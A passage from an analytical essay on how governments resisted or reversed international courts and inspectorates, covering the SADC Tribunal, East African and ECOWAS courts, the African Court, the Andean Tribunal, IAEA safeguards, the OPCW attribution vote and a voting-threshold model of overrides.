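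On the merits, the judges unanimously found that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts and owed them fair compensation. They also found, by four votes to one, racial discrimination, noting that the land had gone mainly to members of the ruling party. Judge Onkemetse Tshosa dissented on discrimination, reasoning that any redistribution would affect whites most because they owned most of the farmland.

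Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, think a ruling limited to access to the courts would have been a mostly symbolic victory for the farmers. The European Court established direct effect and primacy in minor disputes, whereas the SADC Tribunal extended its jurisdiction to new subjects in a case that also condemned the central policy of one of the region's most admired liberation leaders.

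### How Zimbabwe closed the Tribunal

ESCR-Net's *Mike Campbell and Others v. Republic of Zimbabwe* reports that Mugabe dismissed the judgment as "absolute nonsense" and that Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce it. In June 2009 the Tribunal found Zimbabwe in contempt and reported it to the Summit, the meeting of SADC's heads of state, which could impose sanctions. Zimbabwe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, replied with a 42-page memorandum arguing that the Tribunal had never legally existed because two-thirds of the members had not ratified its protocol. Most lawyers thought the protocol had taken effect when the heads of state adopted it. Zimbabwe had also appointed a judge and defended the case, much as the Dominican Republic had done before denying the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

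The August 2010 Summit ordered a six-month review of the Tribunal and did not renew the terms of five judges, which left only four, too few to accept new cases. Zimbabwe announced that the Tribunal had been suspended. SADC's executive secretary denied it, but in practice Zimbabwe was right. The Tribunal's protocol did not provide for judges to stay on until they were replaced, and appointments needed every member's consent, so one government could empty the bench by blocking appointments, as the United States later did at the WTO.

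Lorand Bartels of Cambridge University, who wrote the review, concluded against Zimbabwe that the Tribunal was lawful and could hear human rights complaints from individuals. The region's justice ministers recommended reappointing the judges, but in May 2011 the Summit confirmed a moratorium on all cases. In 2012 the ministers proposed a compromise that kept individual access, made human rights jurisdiction depend on a further agreement and left the *Campbell* judgment in force. The Summit rejected that too. Alter and colleagues report claims by several insiders that SADC officials helped Zimbabwe alter the official account of the meeting.

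In August 2014 the Summit adopted a new protocol that limits the Tribunal to disputes between member states and lets a member leave its jurisdiction on 12 months' notice. The protocol does not appear to have entered into force. On the judgment's seventeenth anniversary, Campbell's son-in-law wrote in *SADC Tribunal Still Closed* (Freeth, 2025) that the Tribunal had not reopened.

The Tribunal had almost no authority over Zimbabwe's government, but South African courts treated its rulings as law. In 2013 the Constitutional Court upheld an order letting the farmers enforce a costs award against Zimbabwean property in South Africa, and Zimbabwe paid about $20,000 to avoid a forced sale. In December 2018 the same court held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully by taking part in the Tribunal's suspension and signing the 2014 protocol. His successor withdrew the signature.

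### Kenya and the East African Court

In 2006 the East African Community consisted of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Its treaty required their parliaments to elect members of a regional assembly. Kenya instead divided its seats among the parties according to their strength in parliament, and opposition politicians led by Anyang Nyong'o challenged the list. On 27 November 2006 the East African Court of Justice called the process a "fictitious election" and barred the Community from recognising Kenya's nominees until the court had decided the case.

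Kenya first tried to have the court abolished, but Uganda and Tanzania refused. It then accused the court's two Kenyan judges of corruption and asked them to withdraw from the case. Its lawyers had to apologise when it emerged that the government had praised one of the judges on his retirement from the Kenyan bench. Kenya had more success changing the treaty, through amendments that its attorney general drafted and the three presidents endorsed on 14 December, 17 days after the ruling. The amendments created an appeals division, added grounds for removing judges, excluded from the court's jurisdiction matters that the treaty left to national bodies, and gave individuals only two months to bring a case.

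Lawyers challenged these amendments before the court that the amendments were meant to restrain. In 2008 the judges held that the governments had broken the treaty by not consulting the public, but they left the amendments in place and required consultation only for future changes. The Indian judges in *Golaknath* had also applied their ruling only to future amendments.

Kenya also lost the dispute over the assembly seats. Its neighbours supported the court, and in May 2007 Kenya's parliament changed its rules and held new elections. The court therefore had authority over the government that had tried to abolish it.

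It then expanded into human rights. The East African treaty postponed the court's human rights jurisdiction until the members adopted a protocol, which they have not done. *Katabazi* (November 2007) arose after Ugandan security forces surrounded the High Court and rearrested treason suspects whom its judges had just granted bail. The East African judges accepted that they could not rule on human rights as such, but held that they would not "abdicate" their duty to interpret the treaty's principles, including the rule of law, merely because a complaint also involved human rights. This was bolder than *Campbell*, because the SADC Treaty had not expressly postponed the question. No government attacked the ruling in a comparable way, though the appeals division has strictly enforced the two-month limit and dismissed several credible complaints as late.

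### The Gambia and the West African court

The member states of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave its court jurisdiction over human rights in a 2005 protocol, so the court did not have to infer it. Individuals can sue there without first going to their national courts. In June 2008 the court found that the Gambia had unlawfully detained a journalist, Chief Ebrima Manneh, and ordered it to release him and pay him $100,000. A year later it allowed a second journalist, Musa Saidykhan, to proceed with a claim of torture.

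In September 2009 the Gambia proposed to amend the protocol so that complainants would have to exhaust national remedies and then sue within 12 months. The court could also apply only treaties the defendant state had ratified, and the Gambia had not ratified the UN convention against torture. Officials at the ECOWAS Commission, the community's secretariat, alerted human rights groups, which publicised the plan and filed an emergency suit. A committee of legal experts rejected the proposals, and the justice ministers endorsed its advice in October.

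The court kept its jurisdiction but did not gain authority over the Gambia, which still had not complied with either judgment by 2016. The judges have since condemned clear abuses but refused requests to interpret their powers more broadly. In January 2025 Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS, mainly over its response to their military coups, and so are no longer subject to its court.

### Why the outcomes differed

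All three campaigns needed the other members' consent, and all three courts were only a few years old.

| | East African Court | ECOWAS Court | SADC Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leading the campaign | Kenya | The Gambia | Zimbabwe |
| Time from ruling to collective decision | 17 days | 16 months | 45 months |
| Changes adopted | Appeals division, two-month limit, new grounds for removing judges | None | End of individual access |
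| Compliance with the ruling | Yes | No | No, apart from the payment in South Africa |

Alter and colleagues, who conducted more than 50 interviews in the three regions, argue that the results depended on whether officials followed normal procedures and whether lawyers and campaigners could use them. In West Africa the secretariat gave notice of meetings, so opponents of the Gambian plan had time to organise. Kenya avoided consultation by calling hurried meetings. In Southern Africa the secretariat at first resisted Zimbabwe but later shut out the Tribunal's supporters. The regional lawyers' association was short of money and based in a different country from both the secretariat and the Tribunal.

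They reject simpler explanations. The Gambia is small, but its proposals were the mildest of the three, and larger states that had also lost cases could easily have supported them. Land was a highly contentious subject, but the region's justice ministers repeatedly backed compromises that kept individual access.

This account explains the West African result well, but three cases are too few to show which influence mattered, because the court with the best-organised supporters also faced the weakest opponent and had the clearest mandate. The rules on judges' terms seem to matter more than Alter and colleagues allow. An ECOWAS judge stays in office until a successor arrives, so the Gambia could not have emptied the bench by refusing to agree on appointments. Alter and colleagues treat the gap in the SADC rules as an oversight that Zimbabwe exploited, and doubt that better rules would have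 saved the Tribunal after such a ruling. But by their own account, the lack of judges eventually forced the other governments to accept Zimbabwe's terms.

The judges could see the danger, but when Alter and colleagues asked why they had not backed down, they said they had to follow the law. A former SADC judge explained that the applicant had been given a remedy and "it needed to be enforced". A trustee in Alter's sense would behave this way, but it would also need someone willing to carry out its decision.

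### Withdrawals from the African Court

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's court in Arusha, Tanzania, hears cases brought by individuals only if their state has made a separate declaration under Article 34(6) of the court's protocol. A government that wants to escape the court can withdraw its declaration without persuading its neighbours. Twelve states have made the declaration, and five of them have withdrawn it.

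Rwanda was the first to withdraw its declaration, in early 2016, days before a hearing in the case of Victoire Ingabire, an imprisoned opposition leader. The protocol does not mention withdrawal. In 1999 the Inter-American Court had refused to let Peru withdraw a similar declaration, but in June 2016 the African Court held that a state may withdraw because the declaration is voluntary. It also required a year's notice, which is not in the protocol, and held that pending cases continue. In 2017 it found that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's freedom of expression.

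Tanzania, the defendant in more cases than any other state, withdrew in November 2019. Benin followed in March 2020, a year after the court ordered it to annul the conviction of Sébastien Ajavon, a businessman and opposition politician. Côte d'Ivoire withdrew in April 2020, within days of an order to suspend an arrest warrant against Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who was running for president. Tunisia withdrew in March 2025, after the court had ordered it in 2022 to repeal the decrees by which President Kais Saied took over most of the government's powers.

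The court has interpreted its mandate broadly. In 2016 it held that the African Union's charter on democracy and elections was a human rights instrument, which let it rule on the make-up of Côte d'Ivoire's electoral commission. But most of the withdrawals followed orders that protected a government's opponents, which a court can issue without extending its mandate. Some states have complied with the court's rulings. Burkina Faso, for example, ended prison sentences for defamation after the court ruled for the journalist Lohé Issa Konaté in 2014. However, Tunisia's withdrawal left in force only seven of the twelve declarations that let individuals sue, and individuals had brought nearly all the court's cases.

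### The Andean Tribunal

Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela set up the Andean Tribunal in 1984 to interpret the law of their common market, and copied the European Court's design. National judges can refer questions to it, the community's secretariat can bring cases against states, and its judges serve renewable six-year terms. Alter and Helfer's *Nature or Nurture?* uses the two courts as a natural experiment to test an assumption many scholars make, that judges seek power by nature and only their court's rules hold them back. If so, two courts with the same rules should behave alike.

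Alter and Helfer compare roughly the first 25 years of the European Court and the Andean Tribunal. From 1960 to 1985, the European Court gave 1,808 preliminary rulings and 305 decisions on whether states had broken European law. From 1984 to 2007, the Andean Tribunal, which served a smaller population, gave 1,338 preliminary rulings and 85 decisions on whether states had broken Andean law. Alter and Helfer read all 1,338 Andean preliminary rulings to look for expansionist lawmaking, which they define as creating obligations that reduce governments' discretion and that neither the treaty text nor the drafters' intentions support.

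Researchers found little expansive lawmaking by the Andean Tribunal of Justice. The Tribunal adopted the doctrines of primacy and direct effect, but the Andean negotiators had expected it to copy both from the European Court of Justice. Otherwise it generally respected the discretion that Andean law left to governments, even when litigants argued for a broader reading.

Intellectual property was the exception. It accounts for over 90 per cent of the Tribunal's rulings, most of them about whether a company could register a trademark. The Tribunal has extensive authority in this one subject, where national trademark and patent offices apply its rulings daily and the businesses, lawyers and judges who work in the field treat them as binding. It has also ruled against governments there, holding in the early 2000s that Peru, Ecuador and Venezuela had broken Andean law by allowing patents on new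 uses of known medicines.

Alter and Helfer attribute the difference to outside support. They argue that judges expand the law when officials, national courts, agencies and organised litigants encourage them and help carry out the rulings. The European Court had such support from lawyers and national judges across its field, but the Andean Tribunal had it only in intellectual property. Their *Legitimacy and Lawmaking* extends the comparison to the ECOWAS court, which has similar powers and has also been more cautious than the European Court.

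The comparison with Europe is not perfectly controlled. Until 1996 private parties could not bring complaints against states to the Andean Tribunal, and it could not examine the facts behind a national judge's question. Withdrawal was also a more realistic threat. Chile had left the Andean bloc in 1976, before the Tribunal existed, and Venezuela left in 2006, while no state left the European Community in the years Alter and Helfer studied. Neither government left because of the Tribunal, but its judges could see that members did leave. These differences may explain some of the Tribunal's general caution, but not why the same judges, under the same rules, were bolder in intellectual property than elsewhere.

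## Inspectors and technical secretariats: the IAEA and the OPCW

Inspectorates have to interpret agreements, as courts and tribunals do, because an inspector who asks to see a building must first have concluded that the agreement lets her see it. Unlike courts and tribunals, they do not hear two sides or give written reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the 1993 convention that bans chemical weapons. Both are common models for the technical bodies in draft AI agreements, and both gained powers that some member states say they never granted.

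### What the standard agreement allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). The state accepts checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It declares the material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors verify the accounts using their own measurements, seals and cameras.

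On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to points agreed with the state beforehand, and the text limits their time at a reactor to a sixth of one person's working year. The state can also reject individual inspectors. The Agency may make a special inspection to go elsewhere if it considers the state's information inadequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities, but it must still consult the state and obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State".

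If the state refuses, either side can take the dispute to arbitration, and the state can ask the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, to consider it. The Board can also call on the state to act at once if it decides that the action is essential and urgent. If the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. Arbitrators may not review that finding, so the governing body of one party to the safeguards agreement, the IAEA, makes the final decision on the most serious question.

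### Looking for what a state has not declared

For about twenty years, inspectors visited declared facilities and did not search elsewhere. The central dispute about the IAEA's mandate is whether the agreement allowed more. Paragraph 2 of the standard text gives the Agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards are applied to all nuclear material. Rockwood, a lawyer at the Agency from 1985 to 2013, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that "all" includes whatever a state has concealed. Rockwood has good evidence from the drafting, because the negotiators rejected a South African proposal to limit inspections to material that the state had reported.

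The Agency's early practice suggests a narrower reading, but Rockwood treats it as a practical habit, not a legal position. Under the Vienna Convention, practice must also show that the parties agreed on that reading, and a failure to look is weak evidence that they did. Some critics accept that the Agency may follow up signs of hidden material but deny that it may search for them. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared this with looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

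The text therefore supports Rockwood on what the Agency must verify but less so on how, because the rules on access assume that the state will cooperate.

### Iraq and North Korea

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting under a Security Council resolution found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where the IAEA regularly inspected other buildings. The Board responded by stating its powers more firmly. In September 1991 it asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete as well as correct. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the Agency's right to conduct special inspections and to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful use was under safeguards.

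North Korea tested this position a year later. Its first declaration did not match the Agency's samples, which suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two sites near the Yongbyon reactor where it suspected the waste from this work was stored, and showed the Board American satellite photographs of them. In late February 1993 the Board, without a vote, called the access "essential and urgent", a phrase from the standard agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only urged it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but did not open the two sites to inspection, and in 2003 it left the treaty. The Agency does not appear to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since.

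Critics later said that these decisions concerned individual countries and that the 1992 statement was only a chairman's summary. Rockwood answers that all the standard agreements are identical in substance and that the Board had also used a chairman's summary in one of its two findings against Iraq. Her first reply is persuasive, because the same words can hardly mean one thing for North Korea and another for Iran. But it implies that other governments interpreted the agreements of states with no seat on the Board.

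### Part 1 and Part 2

At the end of 1993 the IAEA secretariat began work on stronger safeguards. The work was called Programme 93+2 because its deadline was the NPT conference two years later. In March 1995, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the Board divided the proposals into those that existing agreements authorised and those that needed further consent.

The secretariat put the first group of measures into effect itself. It began to evaluate each state as a whole instead of facility by facility, using more sources of information, and made more use of new techniques such as testing dust for traces of nuclear material. The Board never voted to grant these powers. A 1996 IAEA report records that the Board "noted" the secretariat's intention to proceed, on the understanding that consultations would settle members' concerns.

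The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, which the standard agreement exempts. It must also admit inspectors to many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice. The Agency could not impose the protocol because both parties must consent to any amendment of a safeguards agreement. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, the General Conference of all IAEA members still calls joining the "sovereign decision of any State". By November 2022, 134 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified a protocol.

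Asking for consent gave the Agency's critics an argument. In New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards*, one contributor reasons that the protocol would have had no purpose if the standard agreement already let inspectors check for undeclared material. He adds that Brazil's representative drew the same distinction at the Board in 1995. Rockwood replies that the standard agreement sets the task and the protocol supplies better tools for it. Her answer is stronger, because special inspections are slow and confrontational and an agency could reasonably want something more routine. But the Brazilian remarks show that not all Board members shared her view when they sorted the measures.

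The argument matters most for a country like Iran, which applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. In 2012, Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* argued that even the Security Council's 2006 sanctions resolution had not enlarged the Agency's authority to judge Iran's compliance. The Board has not accepted such limits. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its standard agreement, partly because Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Russia and China were among the three against.

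### Russia and the state-level concept

Assessing a country as a whole also let the Agency save effort. If it concluded that a state had no undeclared material, it might inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times. From 2001 it wrote tailored plans for such states, 53 of them by 2014, and it intended to extend the method to all other states. The secretariat called this the state-level concept.

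Russia objected in 2012, although it had supported the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, has no standard agreement. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, connects this change of position to a speech that July in which President Vladimir Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously. But the objections had substance. Berdennikov (2014), in his *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, said that under the old system the type of facility and the amount of material determined how often inspectors came. Under the new one, the secretariat would decide, using factors such as how well a state cooperated, and might rely on intelligence from that state's enemies. He wanted the Agency to disclose the origin of any outside information and defend it before the Board.

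Hibbs points out that Russia itself had given the IAEA information about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002. The Iraqi example supports both sides. The United States had accepted a false allegation that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme, so the danger Berdennikov described was real, but the Agency had doubted the allegation.

The members settled most of the dispute by asking for explanations. Their General Conference requested a report in 2012, found the 11 pages it received in 2013 too thin, and asked for more. After months of consultations, the secretariat produced the much longer *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014). There it promised that the concept would not create new rights or obligations or change the interpretation of existing ones, and that political considerations would play no part in its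 choice of factors. In September 2014 the General Conference adopted by consensus a resolution that requires the state's agreement on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. The secretariat kept the right to use outside information and to decide which information to trust.

Russia could cite the promise about interpretation as a limit on the secretariat, but the promise also protected what the Agency had gained in the 1990s. The document that contains it lists detecting undeclared material as an aim for every state with a standard agreement. Berdennikov himself accepted that the Agency could assess signs of undeclared activity in a state without a protocol, and asked only that it take unresolved cases to the Board. The IAEA still used the document as the reference point in a 2024 resolution.

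### The OPCW vote of June 2018

During the Syrian civil war, the OPCW could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them (UN News, 2018). In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the users. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in late 2017.

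Britain and other states then asked for a special session of the OPCW's members, and more than 64 countries approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). On 27 June 2018 the session voted by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to give the OPCW the missing power (McLeish, *Chemical weapons*). The text it adopted, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), requires the OPCW's secretariat to identify those who used chemical weapons in Syria. Elsewhere, the secretariat may help identify the users if the state where the attack happened asks.

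In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018), Russia's delegate argued on legal grounds that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is part of coercion. The argument is weak because a report that names a perpetrator does not force anyone to do anything, and the decision sends the reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General for their consideration.

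His other objection was that the convention gave no OPCW body the power to assign blame, so the members could create that power only by amending the convention under Article XV. An amendment needs votes from a majority of all members and fails if any member votes against it. An ordinary decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 82 votes out of 106 were more than enough, though they came from fewer than half of the 193 members.

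The decision relies on Article VIII, which lets the members decide any question within the convention's scope and act to promote its purpose. Relying on that article alone would be implied-powers reasoning in its loosest form. The decision also cites a more specific rule in the convention's annex on verification, which requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. That rule supports tracing a chemical to its source, but naming the people who ordered its use goes further, and Kalamanov had a reasonable case on that point.

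### Budgets and cooperation after the vote

The losing side next opposed the funding. In October 2018 a 2019 budget that paid for the new work won 27 votes to 5 in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, with 8 abstentions. It needed two-thirds of all members and fell one vote short. Budgets usually passed by consensus, but in November the full membership had to vote on one for the first time, according to The Moscow Times (2018). McLeish reports that it passed 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to send the attribution plans to a working group lost 82 to 30.

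Some of the hostility predated the vote. In April, two months earlier, the Dutch authorities had expelled Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. Russia did not leave the organisation, although Arab News reported in June that Moscow would not rule out abandoning what it called a "sinking Titanic". The opponents could make the work harder to fund, but they did not have the votes to stop it.

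In April 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later OPCW member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia never accepted the team as lawful.

### Interpreting a power and asking for one

By interpreting its standard agreement, the IAEA extended its checks at once to every state that had signed one, including those that would have refused a new commitment. The protocol gave it much better access, but only to states that volunteered. Iran signed a protocol but never ratified it, and North Korea never signed one. A state that accepts a protocol can no longer plausibly dispute the inspectors' right to visit, whereas a special inspection can begin with an argument over whether the Agency may request one.

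The IAEA could combine the two methods because one state's refusal of the protocol did not stop others from accepting it. At the OPCW, a single negative vote would have defeated an amendment, and Syria and Russia would have voted against it. Supporters of attribution could therefore get it only by claiming that the convention already allowed it, which left opponents a legal objection they could repeat every time the budget came up.

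A majority of member states could authorise the OPCW's investigators to name the attackers, but could not force Syria to admit them. President Bashar al-Assad's government refused, so the team had to work from samples, satellite images and interviews.

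## Why rulings are hard to reverse: voting thresholds, appointments and exit

The OPCW's members gave their inspectors a new power with 82 votes, though one vote against could have blocked an amendment to the same effect. Voting rules like these largely decide which readings of an agreement last. A government that dislikes a ruling can try to override it, disable the body that made it or leave, and each option requires the consent of a different number of other governments.

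### The joint-decision trap

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the political scientist Scharpf (1988) asked why the European Community had neither grown into a federation nor fallen apart. He traced this to national governments making the Community's decisions themselves and having to decide unanimously.

Scharpf argued that economists' common defense of unanimity, that nobody will agree to something that harms them, holds only when the parties first sign. At that point, if they fail to agree, each carries on as before. Once a common policy exists and leaving is hard, failure to agree keeps the policy in place, even if most members want to end it. His main example was the common farm policy, which produced huge surpluses at the expense of consumers and taxpayers. By the time governments saw what it cost, they could no longer change it without the consent of every member, including those that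 gained from it.

Such a system also makes its own voting rules hard to change. Scharpf had first studied programmes that West Germany's federal government ran jointly with the *Länder* (the German states). The *Länder* compromised readily on policy, and the federal government needed results too urgently to fight over who had a veto. In the Community, too, reluctant governments accepted policies they disliked more easily than they gave up control over future decisions.

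Scharpf's argument concerned policies that governments had once agreed to. It is stronger for court rulings, because a court can change what happens when governments fail to agree. Before *Van Gend en Loos*, if governments disagreed about whether importers could rely on the treaty, each country's law decided the matter. After the ruling, the Court's rule applied in every member state if they disagreed. The governments had never voted for that rule, but they could remove it only by unanimous vote. Scharpf (2017) adds that the EU treaties are harder to change than most national constitutions, and that the European Court has the final say on what the treaties mean.

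### Seven states on a line

Suppose seven states share one policy, such as the length of a closed fishing season, and their ideal policies are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale. An enforcer's ruling sets the policy at a point *r*. Any state can propose a replacement, and each state votes for a replacement only if the replacement is closer to its ideal than *r* is.

A state whose ideal policy is *r* or lower never supports a proposal to move policy up from *r*, because the move takes policy further from that ideal. Every state with an ideal above *r* supports a small enough move up. So an upward proposal can get at most as many votes as there are states above *r*, and a downward proposal at most as many as there are states below it. The ruling survives if both numbers are below the override threshold.

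| Votes needed to override | Rulings that survive |
|---|---|
| 7 (unanimity) | 1 to 7 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 4 (simple majority) | 4 only |

Suppose seven states, numbered 1 to 7, each want a ruling at their own number. If overturning a ruling requires unanimity, a ruling at 1 stands because state 1 votes against any change, however far the ruling is from what state 7 wants. Only a ruling outside the range can be overturned, such as one at 0, because all seven states prefer 1. If five votes are enough, a ruling at 2 can be overturned because states 3 to 7 all prefer 3. A ruling at 3 stands because only four states want a higher number and only two want a lower one. By the same reasoning, 5 is the highest ruling that stands. With a simple majority, states 4 to 7 can raise any ruling below 4, and states 1 to 4 can lower any ruling above it. Only a ruling at 4 stands, because just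 three states want a higher number and three want a lower one.

An enforcer that knows the voting threshold can plan its rulings to avoid an override. Suppose a judge wants policy at 1 and five votes can override her. If she rules at 1, states 3 to 7 can replace her ruling with 4. If she rules at 3, her ruling stands. Many political scientists assume that judges reason this way. *Political and constitutional overrides* (Larsson 2020) explains that, in these theories, judges compare the final outcome with the best one they could have secured, so even a partial override counts as a loss.

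How far apart the states' aims are matters as much as the voting threshold. If all seven states' ideal rulings lay between 4 and 5, unanimity would protect only rulings in that range. The three NAFTA governments had similar aims when they issued their note, but the WTO's members include both heavy users of anti-dumping duties and the exporters who pay them, so they would struggle to agree on zeroing under almost any voting rule.

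Now suppose a state leaves if policy is more than 5 away from its ideal. Under unanimity, the states can't override a ruling at 1.5, but it is 5.5 away from state 7, so state 7 leaves. Every state stays only if the ruling lies between 2 and 6. If leaving is easier, and states accept a distance of only 3, every state stays only if the ruling is at 4, so the prospect of exit limits the enforcer as tightly as a simple majority would. With a threshold of five votes, a tolerance of 5 changes nothing, because the rulings that states can't override lie between 3 and 5, at most 4 away from any state. The prospect of exit therefore restrains an enforcer most when the voting threshold for overriding it is high.

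A ruling can survive a state's departure. After state 7 leaves, the remaining ideals run from 1 to 6 and a ruling at 1.5 is still safe, though it binds fewer states. Threatening to leave can achieve more than leaving. Scharpf credits Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher with using the threat to win significant changes in European policy, but notes that it is less credible from a country that plainly depends on the Community. Anything that makes leaving less attractive, such as the sunset clauses in investment treaties, widens the range of safe rulings.

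The model leaves out bargaining. A state that gains from a ruling might trade its vote for a concession elsewhere, and Scharpf describes such package deals as the normal way to settle conflicts among governments with vetoes. They work badly when the loss is uncertain or concerns something hard to value, like sovereignty. The model also lets any state make a proposal. In the EU, usually only the Commission can propose legislation, and it has often sided with the Court.

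### Whether the Court of Justice fears an override

If the threat of override restrains judges, they should rule more often for the side with more votes behind it. Governments can send the European Court written observations on cases in which they are not parties, as several did in *Van Gend en Loos*. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) used these observations to record which side each government supported in rulings from 1987 to 1997. They weighted each government's position by its votes in the Council, where ministers adopt European legislation, and found that governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the rulings. They also tested whether judges respond to the threat that a government will refuse to comply, which is easier if other governments agree with it and will not press it to obey.

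Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, analysed the same data and rejected both findings. They argued that the threat of override was not credible and that non-compliance brought more cases to the Court instead of paralysing it. They also argued that the judges continued in the same direction even when governments did act against a ruling.

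Their claim about the votes is well supported. Most governments stay out of most cases, so the observations rarely show anything close to the majority an override needs. But a threat can work without being carried out, and a court that always anticipated the governments correctly would never be overridden. Alter's complaint about the agent view applies here too, since silence from the governments is consistent with both a cautious court and one they cannot override.

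The correlation could also reflect persuasion rather than fear, since several governments may back one side because its legal argument is good. Larsson and Naurin (2016), in *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty*, addressed this with data on rulings from 1997 to 2008. They recorded how far governments opposed deeper integration and whether the Court ruled for it, and they used the Advocate General's opinion to account for the strength of the legal arguments. The rulings still followed the governments' positions closely.

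Larsson and Naurin also compared voting rules. Judges who fear an override should pay more attention to governments when a qualified majority could reverse the Court than when every government would have to agree, and the rulings fit this pattern. The voting rule does not change how good a government's argument is, so this comparison is better evidence that the threat of an override matters than the overall correlation is. However, cases under the two rules also differ in subject, which may explain part of the gap. Larsson and Naurin do not conclude that governments control the Court. Judges cannot know how the governments would vote, so they watch for signals and sometimes guess wrong.

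### Overrides by ordinary legislation

Part of the dispute is about what counts as an override. Stone Sweet and Brunell count only acts that nullify a ruling. Larsson separates political overrides, which change a ruling's practical effect, from constitutional overrides, which challenge and cut back the court's mandate.

He looked for political and constitutional overrides where they were most likely. He took the 27 cases decided from 1997 to 2008 in which governments with at least 30 per cent of the Council's votes opposed deeper integration and the Court ruled for it anyway. Seven led to a political override and none to a constitutional one. In three of the seven, legislation nullified the ruling, so that a similar claimant would now lose. Two of these concerned support for students from other member states, and the third hospital care abroad. Because he chose the cases for the strength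 of the opposition, seven in 27 is a poor estimate of how often governments override rulings in general.

In the hospital case, *Watts* (2006), the Court relied on the treaty itself. It held that a patient entitled to treatment in their home country could have it in another member state and recover the full cost, and that the health service could not refuse on budgetary grounds. A 2011 directive capped repayment at what the care would have cost in the home country and let governments consider their budgets. The member states could make these changes without amending the treaty because the Court often reads a treaty article differently once legislation covers the subject, and it has let several of these overrides stand.

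A ruling can therefore be easier to reverse than it looks. Reversing one through legislation normally takes a qualified majority in the Council and the support of the European Parliament, which is difficult but far short of unanimity. According to a count that Larsson cites, 66 per cent of the Court's cases do not interpret the treaties. Larsson's doctoral thesis, *Minoritarian Activism*, reports that governments often divide between countries with more liberal economies and those with more social protection, and that backlash follows when governments are sufficiently united.

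Some overrides are slow and partial. In *Laval* (2007), the Court restricted the action Swedish unions could take against a Latvian company that had posted workers to Sweden. A 2018 directive made it easier for unions to demand pay above the minimum but did not address the other two issues in the case.

### The Barber protocol

The member states have also responded to the Court by amending the treaty, which every one of them had to ratify. Their clearest success concerned occupational pensions. The insurer Guardian Royal Exchange made Douglas Barber redundant in 1980, when he was 52. Under its terms, women made redundant could draw a pension at once from the age of 50, but men had to be 55. On 17 May 1990 the European Court held that such pensions were pay, so the different ages broke the treaty's rule of equal pay for men and women.

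Pension funds had relied on different pension ages for men and women for decades and had not saved for equal ones. The Court accepted this and limited the ruling to pension entitlements from the date of the judgment, except for people who had already started proceedings. This limit could mean that every pension payment after that date had to be equal, including payments to men who had retired years before, or that only the pension earned by work after that date had to be equal.

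The 12 governments were already negotiating the Maastricht Treaty, and they attached a protocol that adopted the narrow reading. Under the protocol, benefits from work before 17 May 1990 did not count as pay, with the same exception for existing claimants. A man who worked for one employer from May 1975 to May 2005 could therefore claim equal treatment only for the second half of those thirty years.

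In the model's terms, the wide reading lay outside the range of the 12 governments' ideal outcomes. None of them wanted the larger bill, so none had a reason to veto an amendment. The amendment also took little of the usual effort, because the governments were already rewriting the treaty.

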